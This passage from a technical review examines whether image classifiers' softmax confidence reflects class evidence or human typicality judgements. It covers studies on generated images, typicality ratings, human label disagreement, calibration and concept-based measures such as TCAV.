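| ResNet-101 | Stable Diffusion, difficult images only | 12.6% | 67.7% |

Only the study of cats and dogs also compares confidence. It found that the scores for synthetic images were distributed very differently from those for photographs, with a heavy skew to the right, which in the usual sense of the term means that most were low. It also found that MobileNetV3, a smaller network than VGG-16, classified more images correctly but was less confident in its correct answers.

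For the other rows, accuracy is only a rough guide to confidence. Where accuracy is much lower than on photographs, average confidence has probably fallen too, but by less, as it did on blurred images and missing subtypes. So confidence does not consistently rise or fall on generated images, and it depends heavily on how the images were made and chosen.

A classifier's score on generated images depends on what the generator has learned as well as on what the classifier has learned. When Beerens and colleagues trained the diffusion model on digits that they had altered to fool the classifier, the classifier gave 93.6% of the model's new digits a label other than the intended one. Training on a mix of altered and unaltered digits gave results in between, roughly in proportion to the mix.

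### Who chose the images

Zhang and colleagues' two results differ mainly because of how the images were selected. They generated a large pool of images by combining objects with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. A large version of CLIP classified between 93.8% and 95.8% of this pool correctly, well above its accuracy on ImageNet photographs. To make a difficult test, they kept only images that four networks all misclassified, then had people check that the pictures showed the intended objects. The final test contained 4,835 images.

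That version of CLIP was one of the four, so its accuracy on the final images is zero by construction. Other networks did badly because they share many of its weaknesses. A ResNet-101 and two sizes of vision transformer were 55 to 60 percentage points less accurate on these images than on ImageNet. Selecting images this way is a sensible method for finding weaknesses that networks share, which was Zhang and colleagues' aim, but it means the results can't be used to estimate how networks respond to generated images in general.

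Selection can also raise average confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 600 generated teapots a confidence of 0.9 and 400 a confidence of 0.3, for an average of 0.66. Discarding every image below 0.5, perhaps to remove bad pictures, raises the average to 0.9, while keeping only the images below 0.5 lowers it to 0.3. Neither result is new evidence about the generator or the classifier.

People also select images. Borji gathered pictures that people had chosen to share, from Twitter posts and Google searches, and kept only good-quality ones that people could recognise. The networks often failed on drawings, unusual objects and pictures with more than one object. They did well on pretzels and tractors, but even the best network correctly identified fewer than 40% of the kites, turtles, squirrels, sunglasses and helmets.

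Borji scored answers generously, counting "wall clock" as correct for a clock, so the scoring does not explain the low accuracy. The images themselves might explain it. Borji concedes that kites in particular were hard for people too, even after the images had been selected, and that the results can't fully distinguish the effect of bad pictures from a failure of the networks to generalise.

### Easier to recognise, less varied

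Text-to-image models have a setting called the guidance scale. Raising it makes images follow the prompt more closely, but also makes images from the same prompt more alike. In the standard method, the model predicts the next step both with and without the prompt, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

Fan, Chen and colleagues measured both effects in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023). They generated 50 images for each ImageNet class and classified them with a vision transformer trained on photographs. Recognisability is the average F1 score, which is high when the classifier correctly labels most images of a class and rarely gives that label to other images. Diversity measures how much the images' features vary within a class. They also trained new classifiers on 1.3 million generated images at each setting and tested them on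 real photographs. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion with class names as prompts.

| Guidance scale | Recognisability | Diversity | Accuracy on photographs after training on these images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 48.1% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 47.8% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 41.6% |
| 7.5 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 31.2% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 26.1% |

Recognisability rises by more than half across the rows, although the generator and the classifier stay the same. A comparison of generated images with photographs would therefore give a different result at each setting. The classifier was right on 86.2% of real photographs, so even the most heavily guided images were probably somewhat harder for it. By contrast, CLIP was highly accurate on Zhang and colleagues' pool, but the everyday objects in that pool may have been easier to generate. Fan and colleagues found that generators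 fail to depict some ImageNet classes correctly at all.

The last column is relevant to the degree of learning. The images that the transformer recognised most easily were the worst for training a new classifier, because they covered so little of the variety in real photographs. Variety alone was not enough, however. When prompts added a random place to the class name and its broader categories, diversity at a guidance of 2 rose to 0.84, but recognisability fell to 0.38 and the new classifier's accuracy was only 43.9%.

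*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 on 200 ImageNet classes. Classifiers trained on photographs were better at recognising images from the newer models, which tended to show the object clearly in the centre against a blurred or plain background. But classifiers trained on the newer models' images were worse at recognising photographs. The table shows how well a ResNet-50 did when trained only on images generated with class names as prompts.

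| Training images | Accuracy on new images from the same generator | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium (2024) | 94.6% | 38.9% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 97.9% | 9.9% |

A ResNet-50 trained on the same number of photographs classified 73.0% of the test photographs correctly. The network trained on Qwen-Image's output recognised nearly every new image from that generator but fewer than one photograph in ten. It had learned one narrow version of each class. High scores on generated images are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the whole concept, unless the images vary as much as the real objects. Detailed prompts based on captions of real photographs restored some of the variety, especially for the newer models.

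A classifier can also guide the generation, as in the robust guidance experiments, where its gradients steer the image at every step. The resulting image is partly sampled and partly optimised, so if the same classifier then gives it a high confidence, some of that confidence is simply due to the steering.

### Differences that people do not notice

Generated images can differ from photographs even when they look realistic. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell photographs from the output of leading diffusion models. A ResNet-50 distinguished one model's images from ImageNet photographs with 99.95% accuracy. As a check, they had it separate two sets of images from the same generator, and its accuracy was 51%, about chance. Any part of an image was enough for the network to tell whether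 it was generated.

The differences have persisted as generators have improved. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 identified with 100% accuracy which text-to-image model had made a picture, even after strong random changes to its colours.

Fine texture seems to account for much of the difference. Many generators work on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. Adamkiewicz and colleagues put ordinary photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's compression and expansion steps without generating anything new. They then trained a ResNet-50 on the results and tested it on untouched photographs. Its accuracy fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%. When they filtered the images to leave only fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%.

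A generated teapot can look like a good teapot to people and still come from a different distribution than the classifier's training images. The classifier's confidence might then change because of texture that nobody notices. The class evidence would really have changed, since the network's features would respond differently, even though the teapot would look no more or less typical.

### Searching for images with a chosen confidence

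Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, combined a search with a generator. Their method looks for images that get a chosen confidence, but only among images that are plausible to begin with. It samples an image x with a probability proportional to

P(x) × P(output close to the target | x)

where P(x) is how common the image is in the chosen collection. Static that gets a confidence of 99% has almost no chance of selection, because P(x) is close to zero.

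Booth and colleagues applied this search to CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes containing cubes, spheres and cylinders. One scene had only cubes and cylinders, but the classifier was 97.1% confident that it contained one sphere. When they removed a small red cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%, so the score had depended almost entirely on that one object, which the network took for a sphere. They also searched scenes that had no cubes but included cones, a shape absent from training. In some of these, the classifier was up to 98.5% confident that cubes were present.

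These scenes are ordinary for their collections, so a network can be highly confident that an absent object is present even when the image has no strange pixels. The method shows that such failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are. In 15,000 CLEVR test images, Booth and colleagues found at most 15 confident mistakes for each answer they checked. They found none for "two cylinders", although the search had produced several.

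They also compared two networks that read handwritten digits after learning from labelled house numbers. One had been adapted with unlabelled handwriting, which raised its accuracy on real digits from 61% to 71%. But among generated digits that got high confidence, the adapted network was right on 72 of 100 and the other on 80 of 100. With samples of this size, the difference could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the results on the digit 1, because all ten images that the adapted network confidently labelled 1 were wrong, compared with four of ten for the other network.

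Researchers can also use the search to find images on which a classifier is undecided. For 38 of the 45 possible pairs of digits, Booth and colleagues found images on which the classifier's confidence was split about evenly between the two. They generated these images with a variational autoencoder, which tends to produce blurry images. When they used a GAN, whose digits are sharper and more realistic, they rarely found such images. Either the search worked badly with the GAN, or the classifier was hardly ever undecided about realistic digits.

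To find out which, they trained another classifier to split its confidence between each digit and the next one. With the same GAN, the search succeeded for all ten pairs they tried. The difficulty had therefore come from the original classifier, which was almost always highly confident when the digits were sharp. Real handwriting gave a similar result, with only 12 of 10,000 test digits getting between 40% and 60% confidence for each of two classes. If nearly every clear digit gets a confidence close to 1, the score can barely distinguish a textbook 7 from an odd but legible one.

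## Comparisons with human judgements

People judge some members of a category to be better examples of it than others. English speakers rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, although they know that both are birds. If confidence measures typicality, a classifier's scores should follow these judgements. Several studies have tested this by comparing people's judgements with networks' scores for the same images or words.

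### How people grade examples

The standard typicality ratings come from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. According to *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021), she had 209 native English speakers rate 565 items in ten categories, including birds, fruit, furniture and tools. They rated how good an example each item was of its category, from 1 for the most typical to 7 for the least.

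Typicality ratings predict other behaviour. People are faster to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, and they learn a new category faster from typical examples. They are also more willing to conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar property if they hear that robins have it than if they hear that penguins do.

Rosch explained these effects by family resemblance. Each member of a category shares some features with other members, but no feature has to be common to all of them (Pino, Nascimento and Campos, 2021, *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*). The most typical members share the most features with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories. This gives some reason to expect softmax outputs to match human ratings better than logits do, because the softmax output for "teapot" falls when an image also scores highly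 for "coffee mug".

### Ratings of bananas, pillows and teapots

Lake and colleagues tested both scores on eight everyday ImageNet classes. They searched Google for 16 new pictures of each class, since a network might score an image highly just because it had been trained on it. The pictures varied as much as possible, but each showed one large, unobstructed object from a standard angle. Thirty people in the United States viewed all 16 pictures of a class together and then rated how well each fitted their idea of the class.

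Lake and colleagues tested OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. For each picture, they used the network's output for the correct class, even if its output for another class was higher. For example, OverFeat labelled a red bathtub a dining table, but they used its output for "bathtub". This output equals the network's confidence only when the network labels the picture correctly. The method therefore gave the networks some help, because it relied on the correct label, which isn't used to compute a confidence score.

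The table shows the rank correlation between people's average ratings and the softmax outputs. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The last column is for an older method that counts simple local patterns in the image.

| Class | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | Simple patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
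| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.23 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Nobody had trained the networks to predict typicality, so an average correlation of about 0.67 is substantial, but it is well below the agreement among people. When Lake and colleagues randomly split the raters into two halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.92.

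The figures for single classes are imprecise because each is based on only 16 pictures. A measured correlation of 0.67, for example, is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. The low values for teapots are harder to attribute to chance, since all three networks did worst on that class, but the differences between the networks there could easily be due to chance.

Softmax outputs had no consistent advantage over logits. The average correlation for logits was 0.65 for OverFeat, 0.67 for AlexNet and 0.69 for GoogLeNet. Lake and colleagues caution that comparing the two does not cleanly test whether resemblance to other classes matters, because training already shapes the logits to tell classes apart.

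They also compared each picture's features with the average features of its class, one layer at a time. The match with human ratings improved steadily from the early layers to the last. GoogLeNet was clearly the most accurate of the three networks on ImageNet, but its softmax outputs were no closer to the ratings than those of the other two.

Some of the disagreements suggest that the scores reflected how objects usually look in the training images. People preferred yellow bananas without spots, while OverFeat scored a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly. Lake and colleagues suggest that people compare bananas with an ideal that most real bananas don't meet. People also rated rectangular bed pillows as more typical than decorative couch pillows, while OverFeat scored the couch pillows higher. The ImageNet training set contains few bed pillows, so the network may have learned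 accurately what a pillow usually looks like in that collection.

### Later tests with images

Inbar and Golan used a much wider range of categories. They reanalysed an experiment in which about 30 people looked at five images of the same category and picked the most and the least typical, and they kept 785 categories in which all five images clearly belonged. They took features from five vision transformers and combined each with three ways of scoring an image:

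- by its closeness to the average of the category (a prototype model);
- by how many known examples lie near it (an exemplar model);
- by a weighted sum of its features, as in the last layer of an ordinary classifier.

The best of the 15 combinations correctly predicted which of five images a person would choose as best and which as worst 15.3% of the time. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, since there are 20 possible pairs of choices. Predicting one person's choices from everyone else's, which sets the ceiling, succeeded 32.75% of the time. The best combination's improvement over guessing was a little over a third as large as the ceiling's.

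The best combination used the features of an ImageNet classifier with the prototype model, although its lead over the others was not consistently significant. The weighted sum was the most accurate of the three at naming the category, but not necessarily the closest to people's choices. This is expected because a weighted sum keeps rising with distance from the class boundary, so extreme examples score higher than central ones.

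Roads and Love (2020) also found that more complex networks with better benchmark results did not match people's judgements of similarity better. In *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, they ran more than 380,000 trials in which people saw an ImageNet photograph surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. Similarity differs from typicality, but both depend on how a network arranges images relative to one another.

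In the same study, Roads and Love chose a "representative" image for each of the 1,000 classes by taking the photograph to which a VGG-19 assigned the highest probability of the correct class. Treating these images as typical assumes that a higher probability means a more typical image, which would have to be tested, though the method may well be a sensible way to find clear examples.

In *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016) tested networks on atypical images, which showed strange-looking objects that people could still categorise. AlexNet misclassified 49.5% of new typical images and 75.0% of atypical ones. VGG-19 misclassified fewer typical images (43.7%) but slightly more atypical ones (76.4%). Some of the wrong answers had a confidence of 100%, but these are selected examples from a network with further training, so they don't show how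 often such mistakes happen.

Saleh and colleagues also point out that an image can be atypical without lying near the boundary between two classes. A good classifier can be as confident about such an image as about a typical one, as the earlier application of Bayes' rule to very unusual cats showed.

### Ratings of words

Typicality may also depend on things a picture doesn't show, such as what people know or say about an object. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) compared ten vision models and eight language models on 27 concepts. The language models matched human typicality ratings better than the vision models did, and combining a language model with a vision model did better than any single model.

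Language models also produce softmax outputs, but over possible next words instead of classes, so they can be tested directly on Rosch's items. Misra and colleagues measured the probability models gave to "bird" after "A robin is a", and did the same for the other 564 items. The probabilities had rank correlations of between 0.24 and 0.41 with Rosch's ratings. A simple model that counts sequences of up to five words did almost as well as some of the smaller neural models, so part of this modest agreement may come from common phrases.

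Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, repeated the test on groups of slightly different models, made by switching off random units. The correlation between typicality and the models' probabilities was weaker than results from single models had indicated, and it varied strongly between categories. In categories whose items were common in the training text, typicality explained at most about 20% of the variation in those probabilities.

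Roberts and colleagues also found that, within a group of models trained to fill in missing words, disagreement grew as items became less typical, as one might expect, but it shrank among models that predict the next word. The researchers speculate that this is because people rarely write anything as obvious as "a sparrow is a bird". A word's probability after a given sentence depends on what people write, which need not match what they consider a good example.

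### What a correlation can show

A correlation between confidence and typicality ratings on ordinary photographs doesn't establish that confidence measures typicality. A sharp picture with the object in the centre is easy to classify, which raises confidence, and people may also consider it a better example. If clarity had a correlation of 0.8 with both confidence and ratings, and nothing else linked them, confidence and ratings would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, which is close to what Lake and colleagues found.

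The clarity of the pictures probably does not explain most of their result, since every picture showed a single large object from a standard angle. Difficulty is a more plausible explanation. Saleh and colleagues' networks made many more mistakes on atypical images, and confidence tends to be lower where mistakes are more common. Confidence could therefore follow typicality only because unusual objects are harder to recognise, without containing any further information about how good an example the object is.

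A stricter test would hold difficulty constant. Researchers could take equally sharp photographs of robins and penguins that a classifier nearly always labels "bird", and check whether the robins still get higher confidence. They could also blur the robins until the classifier made as many mistakes on them as on less typical birds. If the robins still scored higher, that would be much better evidence that confidence reflects typicality. The agreement with human judgements must fail outside ordinary photographs, since networks can give nearly full confidence to patterns that nobody recognises as an example of anything.

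### Images on which people disagree

People may disagree about which class an image belongs to and about how good an example it is. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) measured disagreement about class for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The resulting dataset, CIFAR10H, contains 511,400 answers from 2,571 people, about 51 for each image. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which makes some hard to identify.

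CIFAR-10 gives each image one label. Suppose that 60% of people call a blurry animal a cat and 40% call it a dog, and that the official label is "cat". If the network divides its probability between these two classes, the cross-entropy loss for the official label is 0.01 when it gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, and 0.51 when it gives 0.60. Training on that label therefore rewards near-certainty. If the loss is averaged over people's answers instead, it is 1.85 for an output of 0.99 and 0.67 for an output of 0.60.

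If four in ten images that look like this really show dogs, a confidence of 0.99 is far too high, even though the test counts the network's answer as correct. But the photograph shows one definite animal, and a network might use details in a tiny image that people miss. A confidence of 0.99 could then be justified even though people are split. Peterson and colleagues treat people's answers as the best available estimate of the true probabilities.

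They found that ordinary networks did not reproduce the human pattern. The table gives the cross-entropy loss, measured against people's answers, for four convolutional networks. The first column covers the networks trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, and the other columns cover the same networks after further training with different targets. The loss can't reach zero, because people disagree about what some of the images show.

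| Network | Ordinary training | Further training, official labels | Further training, mixup | Further training, people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (pre-activation) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| VGG | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| DenseNet | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| PyramidNet | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Mixup helped some networks considerably, so part of the mismatch was overconfidence. People's answers helped more in every case, since they also show which images are ambiguous and which classes are the likely alternatives.

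Some evidence suggests that people's answers contain real information about the images. In a separate experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network from scratch, either on official labels or on people's answers. Using people's answers raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images. On a harder collection, which included gazelles labelled as deer and zebras labelled as horses, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks also became much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

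Even a network that matched these answers perfectly might not measure typicality, since nearly everyone would label a clear photograph of a penguin "bird", as they would a robin. The spread of labels shows how ambiguous an image is between the ten classes, which softmax outputs can express.

### Equal accuracy, unequal confidence

People's confidence doesn't always follow their accuracy, and networks can show the same kind of gap. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) studied what happens when an image becomes both stronger and more variable. In one task, people judge the average tilt direction of eight striped patches. Raising the contrast makes the task easier, and varying the tilts more makes it harder. When the two changes balance, people are right as often as before but feel more confident.

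Shekhar and Rahnev ran this task and two similar ones on a four-layer convolutional network, a VGG-19 and a ResNet-50. They trained 25 copies of each on 10,000 images per task and chose the test images so that accuracy stayed near 70% at three levels of strength. Confidence rose significantly with strength for all three networks on all three tasks. Average confidence was above 0.9 in most cases, far higher than the accuracy.

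The cause was visible in the output layer. Stronger images moved the average outputs for the two tilts further apart, but they also made the outputs vary more from image to image. The overlap between the two groups and the accuracy stayed about the same, while more of the outputs were extreme. In an invented example, the correct answer's lead in logits follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 1. The network is then right about 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.69. Multiplying the mean and standard deviation by four leaves the accuracy at 70% but raises the average confidence to 0.89.

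This resembles lowering the temperature, except that the scale depends on the image. A single fitted temperature applies equally to weak and strong images, so it can't remove the difference between them, and Shekhar and Rahnev found that the effect remained after temperature scaling. Their result supports the class-evidence reading better than the others, because confidence rose with the strength of the network's response even though the network was no better at the task.

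Psychologists have often explained the human effect by supposing that people ignore evidence against their choice when they judge their confidence. The networks showed the effect without such a rule, which casts doubt on whether the explanation is needed for people. RIKEN (2023), a Japanese research institute, also reported that a network recognising noisy digits reproduced people's inflated confidence. Neither result implies that people and networks form confidence judgements in the same way.

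### Commercial recognisers and people

In *Artificially Intelligent Vision Systems are Overconfident, Like Humans*, Wang, Thai and Moore compared people with four commercial or publicly released systems: Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition, Google Vision and Facebook's Detectron2. To get pictures that the systems could not have encountered online, they paid 100 people to photograph objects in and around their homes, and got 1,208 usable photographs. The systems and a separate group of people then labelled the objects and gave a confidence for each label. To measure accuracy, the researchers had other judges estimate what percentage of people would say that the label applied.

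| Labels | Source | Average confidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Systems | 46% | 44% |
| All | People | 75% | 66% |
| Confidence of 80% or more | Systems | 90% | 63% |
| Confidence of 80% or more | People | 94% | 70% |

Among labels with high confidence, the systems were overconfident by 27 points and people by 24. Across all labels, the systems seem almost perfectly calibrated and people seem overconfident, but Wang and colleagues point out that this comparison is misleading because people named only the most obvious objects, while the systems produced long lists that included many labels with low confidence.

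The measure of accuracy may understate the systems' accuracy. For a picture of a remote control, people offered "remote" and "buttons", while Google Vision returned "indoor" with a confidence of 87% and "font" with 75%. Those labels could be true of the photograph even if few people would mention them. The two scores add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be outputs of a single softmax. The study is evidence about the confidence these products report, and only indirectly about softmax confidence.

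The published paper most closely related to this comparison appears to be Moore's *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, which Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024) places in *Psychological Review* in 2023. A later paper from Moore's group, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models that state their confidence in words or numbers. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. Like people, they were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

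Michael and colleagues note that this pattern needs no special psychological explanation. Difficulty lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only to the extent that the person or model detects it. Any imperfect estimate of one's own accuracy will therefore tend to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. A network can show the same errors in confidence as people for this reason alone, even if its concepts are very different from theirs.

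## Measurements inside the network

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a network's features may hold information about an image that the confidence score doesn't reflect. Researchers have looked for better measures of class evidence in the logits, in the features of earlier layers, and in directions in feature space fitted to examples of a concept. A good measure should be high when the evidence for a class is strong, even if the image also contains another object, and low when the image contains no object of that class.

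### Top logit, feature length and concept direction

The top logit is the largest of the class scores. Leaving out the constants, it is

z_top = the largest value of w_k · φ over the classes k

where φ is the image's list of features and w_k is the list of weights for class k. The feature length measures how active the features are overall, whichever class they favour:

‖φ‖ = √(φ_1² + φ_2² + … + φ_d²)

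A concept direction requires extra data. To get one for "spout", researchers run some pictures with spouts and some without through the network, record the activations in one layer, and fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The weights of that classifier form a list v, which points from "no spout" towards "spout". An image's score is how far its features reach in that direction:

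concept score = (v · φ) / ‖v‖

Canizales and colleagues' cosine also divides by ‖φ‖, so it depends only on the pattern of the feature responses, not on their overall strength. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes.

An invented classifier with three features, for spouts, handles and pumps, shows how the measures can give conflicting results. The feature weights, in that order, are 2, 1 and −1 for "teapot"; −1, 2 and −1 for "coffee mug"; and 0, −1 and 2 for "soap dispenser". The "spout" direction is the first feature.

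| Image | Spout, handle, pump | Confidence | Top logit | Feature length | "Spout" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear teapot | 3, 2, 0 | 0.999 (teapot) | 8 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Faint teapot | 1.5, 1, 0 | 0.96 (teapot) | 4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Teapot beside a soap dispenser | 3, 2, 3 | 0.73 (teapot) | 5 | 4.7 | 3 |
| Suitcase with a large handle | 0, 4, 0 | 0.98 (mug) | 8 | 4.0 | 0 |

Confidence is higher for the faint teapot than for the teapot beside the dispenser, although the second activates the teapot features twice as strongly. The other three measures are higher for the second. Adding the dispenser still reduces the top logit from 8 to 5, because a pump lowers the "teapot" logit. The suitcase has as high a top logit as the clear teapot and a greater feature length. Only the "spout" score reflects that something is missing, and it covers just one part of a teapot.

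These measures have no natural units either. Doubling every feature and halving the last layer's weights would double the feature lengths without changing any logit, so lengths are comparable only within one network. If a network applies layer normalisation just before its last layer, all its final feature vectors have roughly the same length, so the length carries hardly any information. Optimised images can also push the top logit far above its value for any photograph.

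### Missing features and new ones

Low logits on unfamiliar objects could mean either that the network detects new features or that it fails to find familiar ones. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) credits Dietterich and Guyer with the second explanation, the familiarity hypothesis. This hypothesis applies to both confidence and the top logit.

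Some of the evidence comes from counting active features. Dietterich and Guyer trained a DenseNet on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes. On average, images of those six classes produced about ten features with activations above 1, compared with about six for images of the other four classes.

That count doesn't show whether the missing activity concerns the object or its surroundings. To find out, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains. They then blurred the object in each photograph, left the background sharp, and recorded which features changed. A feature that weakens under blurring responds to the presence of something in the object, and one that strengthens responds to its absence. Each feature also has a positive or negative weight for the class, so there are four types of feature.

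They then compared each feature's contribution to the top logit in 857 photographs of unfamiliar objects, such as cats and sofas, with its average contribution for known objects. For the photograph with the lowest top logit, the shortfall was about 7.5.

| Type of feature | Part of the shortfall |
|---|---|
| Responds to presence, counts for the class | 6.23 |
| Responds to absence, counts against the class | 1.11 |
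| Responds to presence, counts against the class | 0.13 |
| Responds to absence, counts for the class | 0.05 |

The network mostly failed to detect features that normally count in favour of the class. If it had detected parts that don't belong to the class, the third row would have been large. Across all 857 photographs, features in favour of the class accounted for nearly all the variation in the top logit. The method misses features that respond only to an object's outline, because blurring leaves the outline in place.

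The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a known object will make it look new. Even in sharp photographs, the top logit separated known from unknown objects only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.67. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell to 0.54.

Another prediction is that a network with more learned features will detect novelty better, because there are more familiar features whose absence it can detect. The experiment testing this used ten classes of CIFAR-100 as known and ten as unknown, and trained a DenseNet either on the known ten alone or on those ten plus the remaining 80. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score still used only the logits of the ten known classes. This result supports the hypothesis less specifically than the blurring experiment does, since almost any theory would predict that training on nine times as many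 classes would give the network better features.

### When unfamiliar objects excite familiar features

An unfamiliar object can have many familiar features, so unfamiliarity does not always show up as missing features. In the same 857 photographs, the unknown objects with the highest top logits activated the features that count in favour of a class more strongly than known objects do on average. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a related problem, the "familiarity trap", in which new categories that closely resemble the training categories tend to get a familiar label with high confidence. Similarly, when a picture contains one known and one unknown object, the known object supplies all the features that the score depends on.

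Small deliberate changes to an image of an unknown class can also raise its top logit. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested a published VGG network that had learned 20 classes, using 180 other classes as unknown. Slightly altering the unknown images raised their typical top logit above that of nearly every unaltered image, known or unknown. The AUROC fell from 0.83 to almost zero, meaning that the altered unknown images nearly always had higher top logits than the known ones. Lowering the top logit of known images was harder, because it can require suppressing several classes at once, whereas raising it only requires exciting the features of any one class.

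The familiarity hypothesis predicts these cases. If a network detects novelty by the absence of familiar features, it will treat a new object that has those features as known. But the cases are evidence against using the top logit or the feature length to measure whether a concept is present. Both measure how many familiar features an image activates, and a suitcase can activate the handle feature just as a mug can.

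### Concepts in scenes and correct answers

If a network builds its answers from recognisable parts, it should classify a bedroom more reliably when it responds well to the bed. Xie, Sarker and colleagues tested this in *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, using ADE20k, a collection of scene photographs in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. They fine-tuned an AlexNet on 16 kinds of scene, which it classified with 74.9% accuracy, and examined 50 photographs of each kind. These photographs contained 370 concepts, such as "bed", "floor" and "stairs".

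The last convolutional layer of this network produces 256 grids of activations, called feature maps. For each map, Xie and colleagues worked out which pixels of the photograph had activated it. They then searched for a small set of maps that together covered the object and little else. The recognition score is the overlap between the object's pixels M and the pixels D that activated the chosen maps:

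recognition score = (pixels in both M and D) / (pixels in M or D or both)

A perfect match scores 1. The average was 0.315. In one bedroom, the bed scored 0.80, a chair 0.29 and the stairs 0.23.

Across the 16 kinds of scene, the average recognition score correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.19). Airport terminals show why the correlation might be so low. The network responded strongly to their floors and ceilings, with average scores of 0.59 and 0.56, but it often misclassified the scenes, perhaps because almost any indoor scene has a floor and a ceiling. Shops would be a better clue, but they appeared in only one of the 50 pictures.

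Xie and colleagues therefore separated concepts that occur in few kinds of scene from those that occur in many, and dropped those that were rare within a scene. Accuracy correlated at 0.45 with recognition of the distinctive concepts and at −0.53 with recognition of the widespread ones. These figures probably overstate the relationships, because there were only 16 data points and the researchers chose the cutoffs for "distinctive" and "rare" through a grid search for the combination with the strongest relationship.

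The recognition score also tends to overstate how well the network recognizes objects. The search uses the object's outline and picks a new set of maps for each picture, so it can find maps that happen to cover a chair even if the network doesn't use them to recognize chairs. The direction of the result is still plausible. A strong response to a floor is good evidence of a floor, but it hardly helps to tell an airport terminal from a corridor. How strongly a network responds to the concepts in an image therefore doesn't measure how much evidence it has for its answer.

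### Testing with concept activation vectors

Overlap scores don't show whether a concept affects the answer. TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", addresses this with concept directions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in 2018. For an image x, it calculates how fast the logit for class k would change if the activations in some layer moved a little way along the concept direction v:

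sensitivity = (gradient of z_k with respect to the activations) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity. A score of 0.9 for "spout" and "teapot" means that a little more "spout" would raise the "teapot" logit for 90% of teapot images.

In the invented classifier, the sensitivity to "spout" is 2 for "teapot" and −1 for "coffee mug". These values are the same for every image because only one linear layer follows the features. In earlier layers, the sensitivity varies from image to image. TCAV measures how much a concept matters to a class, whereas the concept score measures how strongly the concept is active on one image. A network can therefore be very sensitive to spouts even when the image doesn't contain one.

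Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues raise two objections to methods of this kind in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. One concerns the probe dataset, the labelled pictures used to find the concepts. They studied a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes and fitted directions for 32 concepts twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, another labelled collection. The directions worked well on their own collections, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. If both fits had found the network's own direction for a concept, the cosine between the two directions would be close to 1. The average was below 0.1, so the two directions were typically nearly at right angles. The cosine was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

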